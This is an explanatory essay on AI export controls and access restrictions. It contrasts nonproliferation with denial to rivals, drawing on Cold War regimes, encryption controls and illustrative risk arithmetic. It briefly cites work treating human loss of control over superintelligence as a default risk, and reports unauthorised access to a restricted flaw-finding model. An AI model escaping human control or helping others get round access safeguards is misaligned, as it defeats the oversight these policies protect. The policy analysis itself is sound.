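# Restricting AI capabilities: stopping their spread or denying them to rivals

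## What is the difference between nonproliferation and denial to rivals?

Governments and AI companies restrict who may buy, copy or use the most advanced artificial intelligence. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export certain advanced computing chips to China, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give only selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, rather than release it generally. People defend such restrictions as a way to stop capabilities from spreading or to deny them to rivals, and often for both reasons at once.

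Nonproliferation means limiting how many states, companies, groups or people can use a dangerous capability at will, whoever they are, usually with an exception for those who already have it. Denial to rivals means withholding a capability from named adversaries, while others may have it, to keep an advantage over those adversaries. Both ideas come from nuclear diplomacy and Cold War trade policy.

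Confusing nonproliferation with denial to rivals causes disputes. Zilan Qian has argued that export controls are not "AI safety", and that Americans who call them that damage the cause of AI safety in China. The blogger siliconranch disagreed in *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, but accepted part of the complaint. Much of such a dispute depends on whether the speaker thinks of export controls as a way to stop AI capabilities from spreading or to deny them to rivals.

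### Two questions that separate them

The ally question is whether an AI capability would still be a problem if a trusted ally had it. The rival question is whether it would still be a problem if the rival had it but nobody else did.

Someone who fears proliferation worries even when an ally acquires the capability. A friendly government could lose it to thieves, pass it on, have an accident with it or come under worse leaders, and its good intentions today prevent none of this. The same person worries about a rival being the sole holder, but no more than about any other single state, and much less than about fifty holders. Someone who wants denial is happy for an ally to have the capability and considers a rival as sole holder the worst case.

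Mythos Preview, for example, is a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws. Anthropic says it found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

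An ally's banks and hospitals run the same software as everybody else's, so an ally with this model could do a lot of good by patching it, but could also lose control of the model. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) says Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access to the model after Bloomberg News reported that a small group in a private online forum had got in. This was within weeks of a launch limited to about fifty organisations that Anthropic chose. Each additional holder, however friendly, gives outsiders another possible way in. An ally having the model is therefore still a problem, though a smaller one than a criminal gang having it.

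The answer to the rival question is also yes, because a hostile state that alone had the model would know of security holes its enemies had not found and could use them before anyone patched them. But the argument is arguably weaker than it looks. By Anthropic's account, models can now surpass all but the most skilled humans at this work, and a large state's intelligence service presumably employs some of those humans already. The model would let such a state do more of this work and do it faster, while it would give a ransomware gang an ability it never had.

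A government that restricts flaw-finding AI could therefore have either reason, and its actions may indicate which one better than its statements do. In spring 2026 the White House objected, on grounds of security and computing power, when Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Because these were civilian companies that Anthropic had approved, a wish to limit the number of holders explains the objection more easily than denial to rivals does. The concern about computing power fits neither rationale, since officials feared that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use, The Star reported.

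An AI that plans military logistics would work out which ship carries which spare parts, how much fuel a brigade will need, and what to reroute when a bridge is down. The Bureau of Industry and Security named logistics among the Chinese military uses of advanced computing that it wanted to hinder. Few people in Washington would mind if Japan had such a planner, and a terrorist cell would gain almost nothing from it, because it has no fleet to route. But if China had it and the United States did not, Chinese forces could move sooner in a crisis and stay supplied for longer. Restricting the planner is therefore almost purely denial, because Washington would worry about a rival having it but not an ally. If every army had the planner, the advantages would largely cancel out. That would not be true if everyone had the flaw-finder, at least until the flaws were patched.

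Both of these are capabilities, and the questions only have clear answers when asked about a specific capability rather than "AI" as a whole. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a similar objection, arguing that AI is far more widely applicable than nuclear technology, lacks inputs that anyone can reliably withhold, and affects the strategic balance by degrees. Breadth is the most relevant of these points here. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill with software flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning. The same model can presumably draft a supply schedule, so restricting access to it because of one capability also restricts the other.

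In mid-2026, the Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful American models, as Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) two days after the government lifted its export controls on two Anthropic models. Restricting allies is evidence of nonproliferation, but not proof, because a government can also withhold a model from its friends in order to bargain with them. Axios described a White House that judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race. Critics writing in Lawfare see a financial motive. They think American policy wrongly assumes that the country can capture most of the profits of AI by reserving its best models for itself and denying them to rivals.

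### Why a few may keep it, and why most may buy it

Letting the present holders keep a capability that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands is less hypocritical than it can seem, because the risk grows with the number of holders. Suppose that each holder has a 2 per cent chance every year of misusing the capability or losing it to somebody who will. The yearly chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the yearly chance for each holder and *n* is the number of holders. That is about 6 per cent with three holders and 64 per cent with fifty. Disarming one of the original three would only reduce the 6 per cent to 4 per cent, and might take a war. Nearly all the gain comes from stopping the other forty-seven from getting the capability, which requires the help of the three, since they are the most likely suppliers.

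The 2 per cent figure is hypothetical. Real holders vary in how careful they are, and their risks are not independent. One leak can create a hundred new holders in an afternoon, which strengthens the case for keeping the number small but also gives somewhat less reason to trust the existing few.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build this exception into their plan. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, and they use "nonproliferation" only for keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Under this plan, China keeps its AI capabilities and has its own reasons to help enforce nonproliferation. Strengthening a country's own economy and army is a separate aim, which they call competitiveness.

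Denial needs a named adversary, while the "rogue actors" that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to exclude include groups nobody has heard of yet. A sceptic might reply that "rogue actors" is just another list of enemies, which would make nonproliferation a form of denial. The sceptic is partly right, because the exception for existing holders benefits those who already have the capability. Even so, rivals can agree to exclude rogue actors. Washington and Beijing can both want to keep a tool for designing pathogens from a doomsday cult, but they cannot both want China to have worse logistics than America.

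Denial is about relative advantage, the gap between what the American military can do with AI and what the rival's can do. Selling chips to Japan doesn't improve the rival's capabilities, provided the chips stay in Japan, and the revenue may pay for research that improves America's. So a government can consistently refuse one buyer while seeking sales to all the others. But diversion, the passing of a controlled item from a permitted recipient to a forbidden one, turns a harmless sale into a transfer to the rival. That risk alone may lead a government set on denial to police what its allies do with the chips.

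The same policy can attract supporters of both nonproliferation and denial. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), which draws on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics, describes a camp that wants to confine cutting-edge AI to the United States and a small group of allies. Some of the camp's arguments concern denial, because they are about preserving a lead over competitors. Others concern nonproliferation, because they warn that a race among three, four or more AI powers would leave everyone less room for testing and guardrails, even if every newcomer were friendly. Both kinds of argument are used for excluding the United Arab Emirates, although it is not America's main adversary. Its data centres might leak secrets to China, and it would add another power at the frontier. Better security would address the first concern but not the second.

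### Two aims that look similar

A company that stops a customer from misusing its model is doing something narrower than nonproliferation or denial to rivals, because of what the customer gets.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Everyone with suitable hardware then becomes a holder, and the developer can't recall the copies. API (application programming interface) access lets customers use a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. Participants in Project Glasswing get API access through Anthropic's own service or one of three cloud companies. Anthropic can monitor what they do, refuse particular requests and cut them off. Because they need Anthropic's permission to use the capability,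 they are less than holders, though a customer with few limits and no monitoring comes close to being one.

Preventing misuse means judging what customers ask for. Anthropic has described safeguards that detect and block a model's most dangerous outputs, and in October 2026 it expanded a three-tier access programme under which qualifying security professionals have fewer requests blocked. A customer who is refused help with a break-in may still keep access to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues count such screening among the levers of nonproliferation, and compare it to the checks DNA synthesis firms use to refuse orders for known pathogens. That seems right where the filter is the only thing preventing a customer from using a capability freely. But a company would want to block fraud even if it had no fear of a capability spreading.

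Model outputs complicate this because someone can email a working exploit written by a model to another country without moving the weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the policy debate has focused on chips and weights and largely overlooked outputs.

People also confuse denial with keeping foreign buyers dependent on one's own technology, which in practice works against denial. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in 2025 to let the company sell its H20 chip to China. He argued, as Phenomenal World (2025) recounts it, that America does better if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none. A government cannot make a buyer dependent without allowing sales to it. Winter-Levy distinguishes two further positions. Supporters of "diffusion" want to entrench American AI abroad quickly,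 before Chinese firms take the market. Supporters of "leverage" want to trade access for concessions. Both positions are compatible with a ban on the very best items, and officials who combine either with such a ban will talk about beating China while approving sales to it. One way to tell denial from dependence is to see whether the government lets the rival buy.

### Licences, items, users and uses

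Most of the government restrictions in dispute are export controls, which legally require a licence before an item, software or technology goes to a foreign place or person. Officials reviewing an exporter's application consider what the item is, who will get it and how it will be used. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses commercial goods that could serve as weapons or help to make them (Cremean 2026, *AI Export Controls*).

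Commercial goods of that sort are called "dual-use". The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* defines dual-use items as those with both civilian applications and military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones, a definition that covers advanced chips and most capable models. It also defines "export" broadly enough that an engineer who shows controlled source code to a foreign visitor in a California office has exported it, even though nothing crossed a border.

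Export controls can apply to an item, an end user or an end use. An item control lists products by technical description, and exporters need a licence to send a listed product to the destinations that the rule names. An end-user control depends on who receives the goods, and an end-use control on what they will be used for. Cremean notes that both can cover goods that are on no list. The Bureau of Industry and Security used all three kinds in October 2022. It listed chips above a certain performance and required a licence to send them to China. It restricted a wider set of goods if they were bound for a Chinese supercomputer. It also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face extra licence requirements.

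Controls on how a good is used work only if someone knows the use. American law already forbade unlicensed exports of many ordinary commercial goods to China if the exporter knew they were for a military purpose, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Imposes New Controls*. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained that such knowledge was hard to get because of China's policy of fusing its civilian and military industries. If officials cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones, they have to either allow sales to every buyer in a country or block them all.

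### Official texts that state both aims

Under American law, officials do not have to say which rationale they are following. The statement of policy that Congress enacted in 2018 lists, among the purposes of export controls, both keeping items from being used in "the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction" and preserving "the qualitative military superiority of the United States". The same list also covers human rights, the defence industry and military cooperation with NATO allies.

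Official wording can also mislead. When the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2022 chip rule, it wrote of restricting China's "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development". That aim is denial to a rival, though the mention of nuclear weapons makes it sound like nonproliferation. China has long had nuclear weapons, and the bureau cited an American intelligence estimate that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade. Slowing that growth limits the strength of a known rival rather than preventing another country from acquiring the weapons.

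Private companies also use the language of both nonproliferation and denial. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that skills like those of Mythos Preview would soon "proliferate", possibly beyond actors committed to using them safely. The same announcement later cited those skills as a reason why "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Every allied government and many allied companies could share that lead, but anyone who took the warning about proliferation seriously would have to count each of them as another holder of those skills.

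## Where did the two rationales come from?

Denial to rivals and nonproliferation each got its own institutions during the Cold War, and the same governments used both for more than twenty years. The United States and its allies ran a joint embargo to keep military technology from the Soviet Union and China. At the same time, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from almost every other country, including some that had joined the embargo.

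### An embargo with named targets

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in January 1950. Its members signed no treaty, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), that they had ever written their agreement down. They kept the committee secret until 1953 and never published its control lists. According to Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, secrecy made it possible for European governments to join when they might not have survived a public debate about membership. By 1991 CoCom had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia (National Academies, *Finding Common Ground*, 1991). Its controls targeted the Warsaw Pact countries and the People's Republic of China.

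CoCom kept three lists. Members rarely argued about the munitions and atomic energy lists, because the military purpose of those items was obvious. Most disputes were about the industrial list, which covered civilian goods with military potential, such as jet engines and computers. It divided these goods into three groups. Members needed special permission to sell the most sensitive items. They could sell the second group up to a fixed quantity, and the third in any quantity as long as they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

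A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask CoCom for an exception, and every other member had to agree. In 1977 CoCom rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. The United States also made the most requests, probably because it led the world in computers, which dominated the exceptions. The high approval rate may make the embargo look looser than it was, since governments often kept awkward cases away from the committee and settled them at a higher political level.

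Members never agreed on how much to withhold. American officials often wanted to slow the whole Soviet economy, while the Europeans preferred to withhold only goods with a clear military purpose. The historian Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, points out that very few goods are irrelevant to a country's ability to wage war, so anyone who believed the Kremlin was bent on aggression should have wanted to end all trade. He thinks the Europeans held back because they feared the political and economic consequences. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

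CoCom's treatment of China also changed with politics. During the Korean War, CoCom restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, but it ended the difference in 1957. By the late 1970s Britain wanted to sell Harrier jets to Beijing, and West German officials feared that special favours for China would break up CoCom.

CoCom could not punish violations. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the Communist bloc, but no president ever cut it off. American executives accused French, Japanese and West German firms of evading the rules, mostly on anecdotal evidence. French officials accused Washington of delaying French requests so that American companies could win the business. The best-known breach came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled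 machines for milling submarine propellers. Washington said the machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect.

Soviet buyers could improve their chances of an exception by showing a civilian use, but no promise would have taken their country off the target list. The benefits went to the members, who, as Casey explains, could each worry less that a neighbour would secretly take the sales they had given up.

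### A treaty with the main rival

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which governments began signing in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", even to allies.

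All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, the treaty recognises their right to nuclear power and commits members to share civilian nuclear technology. It also obliges every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. States without the bomb have complained for decades that the five neglect this obligation. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. People who propose an AI treaty on the nuclear model often have a similar exchange in mind, in which countries that accept limits get help with civilian uses.

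Washington and Moscow could agree on the treaty only after they had settled the question of West Germany's access to nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States had considered a nuclear force that NATO allies, including West Germany, would run jointly. Moscow strongly objected to West Germany having any control over nuclear weapons. Between 1964 and 1966 the two superpowers worked out an understanding on nuclear sharing in NATO that preserved the status quo in Europe and denied West Germany a nuclear capability of its own. CNA, an American research organisation, recounts this in *Working with the Adversary* (2023) and considers it the often overlooked deal that made the treaty possible.

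West Germany had belonged to CoCom since 1950. In 1966 it was helping the United States decide which computers the Soviet Union could buy, while the United States was agreeing with the Soviet Union that West Germany should not have nuclear weapons. These policies were consistent because the United States did not mind West Germans owning computers but feared nuclear weapons even in the hands of allies.

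Potter and Bidgood (2018) argue in *Once and Future Partners* that leaders in Washington and Moscow saw that the spread of nuclear weapons would serve neither country. Their book follows the cooperation into nuclear export rules, international inspections and a draft treaty on radiological weapons. In War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, they describe this work as largely unaffected by the political tensions around it, but add that this is no longer true. Its earlier resilience is easier to understand given how little each side had to give up. Both already had large arsenals, and stopping a third country from building one did not change the balance between them.

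### The supplier groups

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had not settled in detail what suppliers could sell and on what conditions, so the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree common rules. The Soviet Union took part, and Washington could find it easier to deal with on this subject than its own allies. According to Casey, much of the difficulty came from Western Europeans who wanted to sell nuclear energy technology without burdensome regulation.

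Governments later set up similar groups for other weapons. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran led in 1985 to the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons and the materials for making them. The Missile Technology Control Regime followed in 1987.

| Arrangement | Whom it restricts | What recipients get in return | Whether rivals belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | The Soviet bloc and China | Nothing promised; occasional exceptions | No |
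| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Every member outside the recognised five | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Yes; China joined in 1992 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Buyers who might divert nuclear goods to weapons | Civilian nuclear trade under inspection | Yes; China joined in 2004 |
| Australia Group | Anyone seeking chemical or biological weapons | Ordinary trade in chemicals and biological materials | Neither Russia nor China |
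| Missile Technology Control Regime | Anyone seeking missiles for weapons of mass destruction | Cooperation on space programmes that do not help such missiles | Russia, but not China |

None of the three supplier groups formally names a target, and any country may apply to join. Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa were once targets of the missile regime and later became members, whereas a Communist state could not get into CoCom by behaving well. But existing members decide whom to admit, and Casey notes that politics has influenced their decisions. China is outside two of the groups, so it faces their controls without a say in them, and Beijing may see this as much like denial.

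### Wassenaar: the rival becomes a member

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of America's allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. Its members closed it on 31 March 1994 but went on using its lists at home while they negotiated a replacement. They brought Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia into the talks in September 1995, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). In July 1996, 33 countries approved the Wassenaar Arrangement as CoCom's replacement.

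Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Their stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons. This is closer to nonproliferation than anything CoCom attempted, but not quite the same, because the text also protects every state's right to acquire legitimate means of self-defence.

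Wassenaar did not keep CoCom's veto, so each member decides for itself whether to allow a sale, even one that another member has refused. For the more sensitive items, a member that approves such a sale within three years of the refusal has to tell the others within 60 days. Changes to the lists need consensus, so Russia can block an addition. France, Russia and Ukraine also put on record that they regard the dual-use list as only a reference list.

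The United States still wanted to restrict particular countries, and it insisted that every founding member of Wassenaar have a national policy against supplying arms and sensitive military technology to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Congressional committees still complained that the new arrangement was weak. John Holum, a senior State Department official, replied in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM." He was right, because a group that decides by consensus cannot run an embargo against one of its own members. The United States worked outside Wassenaar to coordinate export restrictions on Russia, a member, with 37 other countries after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and to seek Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking equipment for China.

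### How American law files the reasons separately

American regulations still record which rationale applies to an item. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item one or more "reasons for control". The national security reason covers mainly goods from the Wassenaar lists, which descend from CoCom's. Nuclear nonproliferation, chemical and biological weapons, and missile technology are separate reasons, and they mostly cover goods that the corresponding supplier group has listed. Other reasons include crime control and regional stability.

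A chart shows exporters which reasons for control require a licence for which countries. The regulations also group countries of concern by the same reasons. Country Group D:1 is for national security, D:2 for nuclear weapons, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missiles. D:1 consists mostly of present or former communist states, including China and Russia. Russia's membership of Wassenaar did not change this, and the regulations exclude it from the group of Wassenaar members that get easier treatment. Israel has long been in D:2, D:3 and D:4 but not in D:1. The United States regards Israel as a friend but does not want to help it build nuclear weapons.

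For example, an exporter of a highly precise five-axis milling machine, which can shape a submarine propeller, looks under category 2 (materials processing), then B (production equipment), and finds entry 2B001. The entry lists both national security and nuclear nonproliferation as reasons for control, because the precision that makes a propeller quiet is also useful for making nuclear weapon parts.

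- Japan belongs to both Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so neither reason requires a licence for a sale there.
- A sale to China needs a licence on national security grounds, and officials ask whether the machine is for civilian use or would add significantly to China's military strength.
- For a sale to Israel, the national security policy favours approval unless the machine is likely to end up in a D:1 country. Officials must still ask, on nuclear grounds, whether it could help to make a nuclear explosive.

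A machine that is not precise enough for 2B001 may still fall under 2B201, which applies for nuclear nonproliferation reasons but not for national security. Below a certain precision, the US government is still concerned that a machine could help another country become a nuclear power, but no longer that it could make a rival better equipped.

This system of listing reasons only partly shows an outsider why an item is on the list. An item can have several reasons, as the milling machine does, and "national security" can cover more than denial. Officials also choose which reasons to list, and these may not reflect everything they considered.

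### Encryption, which people could copy

Software is harder to stop at the border than a milling machine, which weighs several tonnes and has to pass through a port. In the early 1990s the United States tried to restrict the export of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it almost anywhere except Canada.

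American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading the communications of friendly countries as well as hostile ones. The encryption controls therefore applied about as widely as a nonproliferation measure would, although their purpose was to preserve an American advantage. They fit neither rationale well, since Americans were free to use strong encryption at home.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years over possible violations of export law, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, so anyone could legally take the book abroad and scan the code back into a computer.

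Companies had more to lose than hobbyists, so they generally obeyed the export rules and sold weakened products abroad, often with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number, so trying every 128-bit key, the length used in domestic versions of the same products, would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. He did it in eight days, using spare time on machines he already had access to.

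American firms could now point out that foreigners could choose between a weak American product and a strong one from elsewhere. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Control List in late 1996. In January 2000 his administration let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a technical review, and it made publicly available source code much easier to export.

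The controls had some effect before they collapsed. Most people use whatever encryption their software comes with, so weak export versions probably kept a lot of ordinary foreign traffic readable for several years. But a spy or terrorist who cared about secrecy could download Pretty Good Privacy, and these were the people whose messages mattered most. AI model weights are as easy to copy as an encryption program, but the parallel is imperfect because the largest models need costly hardware, while Pretty Good Privacy ran on an ordinary home computer.

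### Wassenaar's attempt to control hacking tools

Wassenaar's members tried again to restrict software in December 2013, after governments that spied on dissidents were found to have European surveillance products. They added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning code that evades a device's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. The entry covered the tools for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

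The United States published a draft rule to apply this in 2015, and many security researchers objected. Researchers who test a client's defences use much the same tools as attackers. Helping a foreign software maker fix a newly found flaw may also mean sending it the knowledge needed to exploit the flaw, so under the draft, researchers could have needed a licence to report a dangerous bug. The Commerce Department shelved the draft, and in 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

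The American rule finally took effect in 2022. It lets exporters send these tools to most private users in most countries without a licence, but restricts sales to many government users in Country Group D. Officials could not distinguish offensive from defensive tools by describing the software, so they based the rule largely on who would receive it.

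## How far must a restriction reach under each rationale?

A government that restricts an AI capability has to decide whom to exclude, which items to cover, whether to include its own citizens, whose help it needs and when to end the restriction. The answers depend on whether it fears the spread of the capability or its use by a particular rival. The flaw-finding model and the military logistics planner illustrate the difference, because the first is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, while the second is a concern mainly if a rival has it.

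### How much one holder matters

Nonproliferation restricts everyone who lacks the capability. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance every year of causing a disaster or leaking the capability to someone who causes one. The yearly chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* holders, which is 4.9 per cent for five holders and 39.5 per cent for fifty.

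If the government removes one of the fifty holders because it is a rival, the risk falls from 39.5 to 38.9 per cent. A government that excluded only its rival would therefore achieve almost nothing if its stated aim was nonproliferation. To reduce the risk to 4.9 per cent, it would have to exclude forty-five holders, most of them countries or companies with which it has no quarrel.

The result changes if the rival is much more dangerous than the others. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent for the rival and 1 per cent for each of the other forty-nine holders, the total yearly chance is 51.1 per cent with the rival and 38.9 per cent without it. Excluding the rival does as much good as excluding about twenty-two ordinary holders. Nonproliferation can therefore justify singling out an actor only if that actor is much riskier than the rest. Hostility alone doesn't show that it is, because a hostile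 state may guard its model weights more carefully than a friendly start-up does.

The 39.5 per cent figure holds only if the fifty holders fail independently. If they all ran the same model with the same faulty safeguard, they would tend to fail together, so a disaster in any given year would be less likely but larger.

The exception for existing holders makes sense only if each holder poses little risk on its own. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the risk is large. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treats human loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. In one of their scenarios, an American national project gains control over AI development worldwide. They rate its risk of misuse as low, because so few people would have the technology, but its risks of war and loss of control as high.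 They favour preparing for a global halt, in which nobody develops frontier AI. If each holder had an independent 50 per cent chance of causing disaster, cutting the number of holders from five to one would reduce the overall chance only from 97 to 50 per cent. People who think each holder's chance is nearer 1 per cent can reasonably accept a few holders.

The count is almost irrelevant to the logistics planner, which worries Washington only in a rival's hands.

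### Why denial spreads to friends

Diversion is the main reason a government set on denial also restricts its friends. Suppose twenty allies are allowed to buy the item, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance every year of letting it pass to the rival. The chance of at least one diversion in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33.2 per cent. Over three years it is about 70 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but a policy aimed at one country can fail in this way even when every permitted buyer is fairly reliable.

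Some allies leak more than others, so a government can aim its restrictions at those. If five of the twenty each had a 6 per cent chance of leaking and the other fifteen only 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 32 per cent. Licences that stopped all diversion through the leaky five would reduce it to about 7 per cent. The United States took a similar approach in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, but exempts companies with American headquarters if they report on their purchases. Four of those countries had become top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*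 (2026).

An ally can remove this reason for restricting it by proving that nothing will leak. If all twenty allies cut their yearly chance of a leak from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one leak in a year would fall from 33.2 to 3.9 per cent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building mechanisms into chips that enforce conditions on their use or let the owner prove compliance. It predicts that many buyers in countries under suspicion would want such proof. Paperwork can provide a cruder form of assurance. The November rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, but exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

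Better security helps less under nonproliferation than under denial, because a holder with perfect security can still misuse the capability. Suppose that half of each holder's 1 per cent risk comes from leaks and half from its own conduct. If all fifty holders stopped every leak, the total risk would still be 22 per cent, more than four times the risk from five holders that had not stopped their leaks. A friendly government that has spent heavily on guards and encryption may therefore qualify for the logistics planner but not for the flaw-finder.

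How strictly a government must police its friends also depends on whether it is restricting chips or model weights. A diverted crate of chips gives the rival some extra computing power, so denying chips can succeed despite smuggling, as long as the volume stays low. One stolen copy of the weights gives the rival the whole model, so a government that wants to keep them from one rival may have to keep them from nearly everybody.

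### Which items to cover

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target covers only the most advanced systems at any given time, while one with a fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, wherever it appears.

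Restrictions meant to deny AI capabilities to a rival usually target the most advanced ones. To keep its military ahead in logistics, for example, the United States needs to withhold whatever is better than what China has, but it loses little by selling China products no better than China's own. As technology improves, the United States can therefore add more advanced items to the restricted list and drop older ones.

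Nonproliferation of the flaw-finder targets a fixed level of capability. A model that can break into a hospital's network remains just as dangerous when newer models are better at it, at least while the hospital runs the same software. Toner points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a rate invented for illustration, a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost $100,000 three years later. A moderately successful criminal could then afford what only large companies and governments could before.

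So a nonproliferation rule has to cover cheaper and more ordinary equipment every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* draws the same contrast with nuclear weapons by describing what enforcement has required. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and even partial enforcement was possible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

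Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The controls are therefore better suited to denying capabilities to rivals than to keeping an existing capability from small groups. They can still serve nonproliferation at the frontier by limiting how many companies and states can create the next dangerous capability.

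A restriction meant to stop dangerous capabilities from being created at all has to cover even more. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, starts from a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence. He argues that controlling chips would not be enough, because AI also improves through better algorithms and data, so governments would also have to restrict research. He cites an estimate that developers produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, an Nvidia processor used in data centres. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a cluster big enough for inspectors to notice.

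### Whether citizens count

Under nonproliferation, an American extortionist who runs an AI that finds software flaws counts as a holder just as a Russian one does. Nonproliferation therefore has to apply at home, which an export control cannot do by itself because it covers only foreign places and people. Controls on nuclear material already apply at home, where being American does not entitle a person to keep enriched uranium.

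The treaty that Scher examines would have a very wide domestic reach. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier research but could keep serving existing models. Scher estimates that perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to watch. The measures he considers include resident auditors, software that monitors employees' work devices, and reviews of research before publication. He also warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

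Denial requires a much narrower restriction. A government that wants an advantage over a rival has good reason to let its own companies and armed forces use the capability freely. Within its borders, it worries about foreigners, because they could take knowledge or files abroad. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models covered foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, but not Americans. Restricting only foreigners is a poor way to reduce the number of dangerous users, because it would exclude a French engineer who had helped to build the model but still let an American fraudster subscribe.

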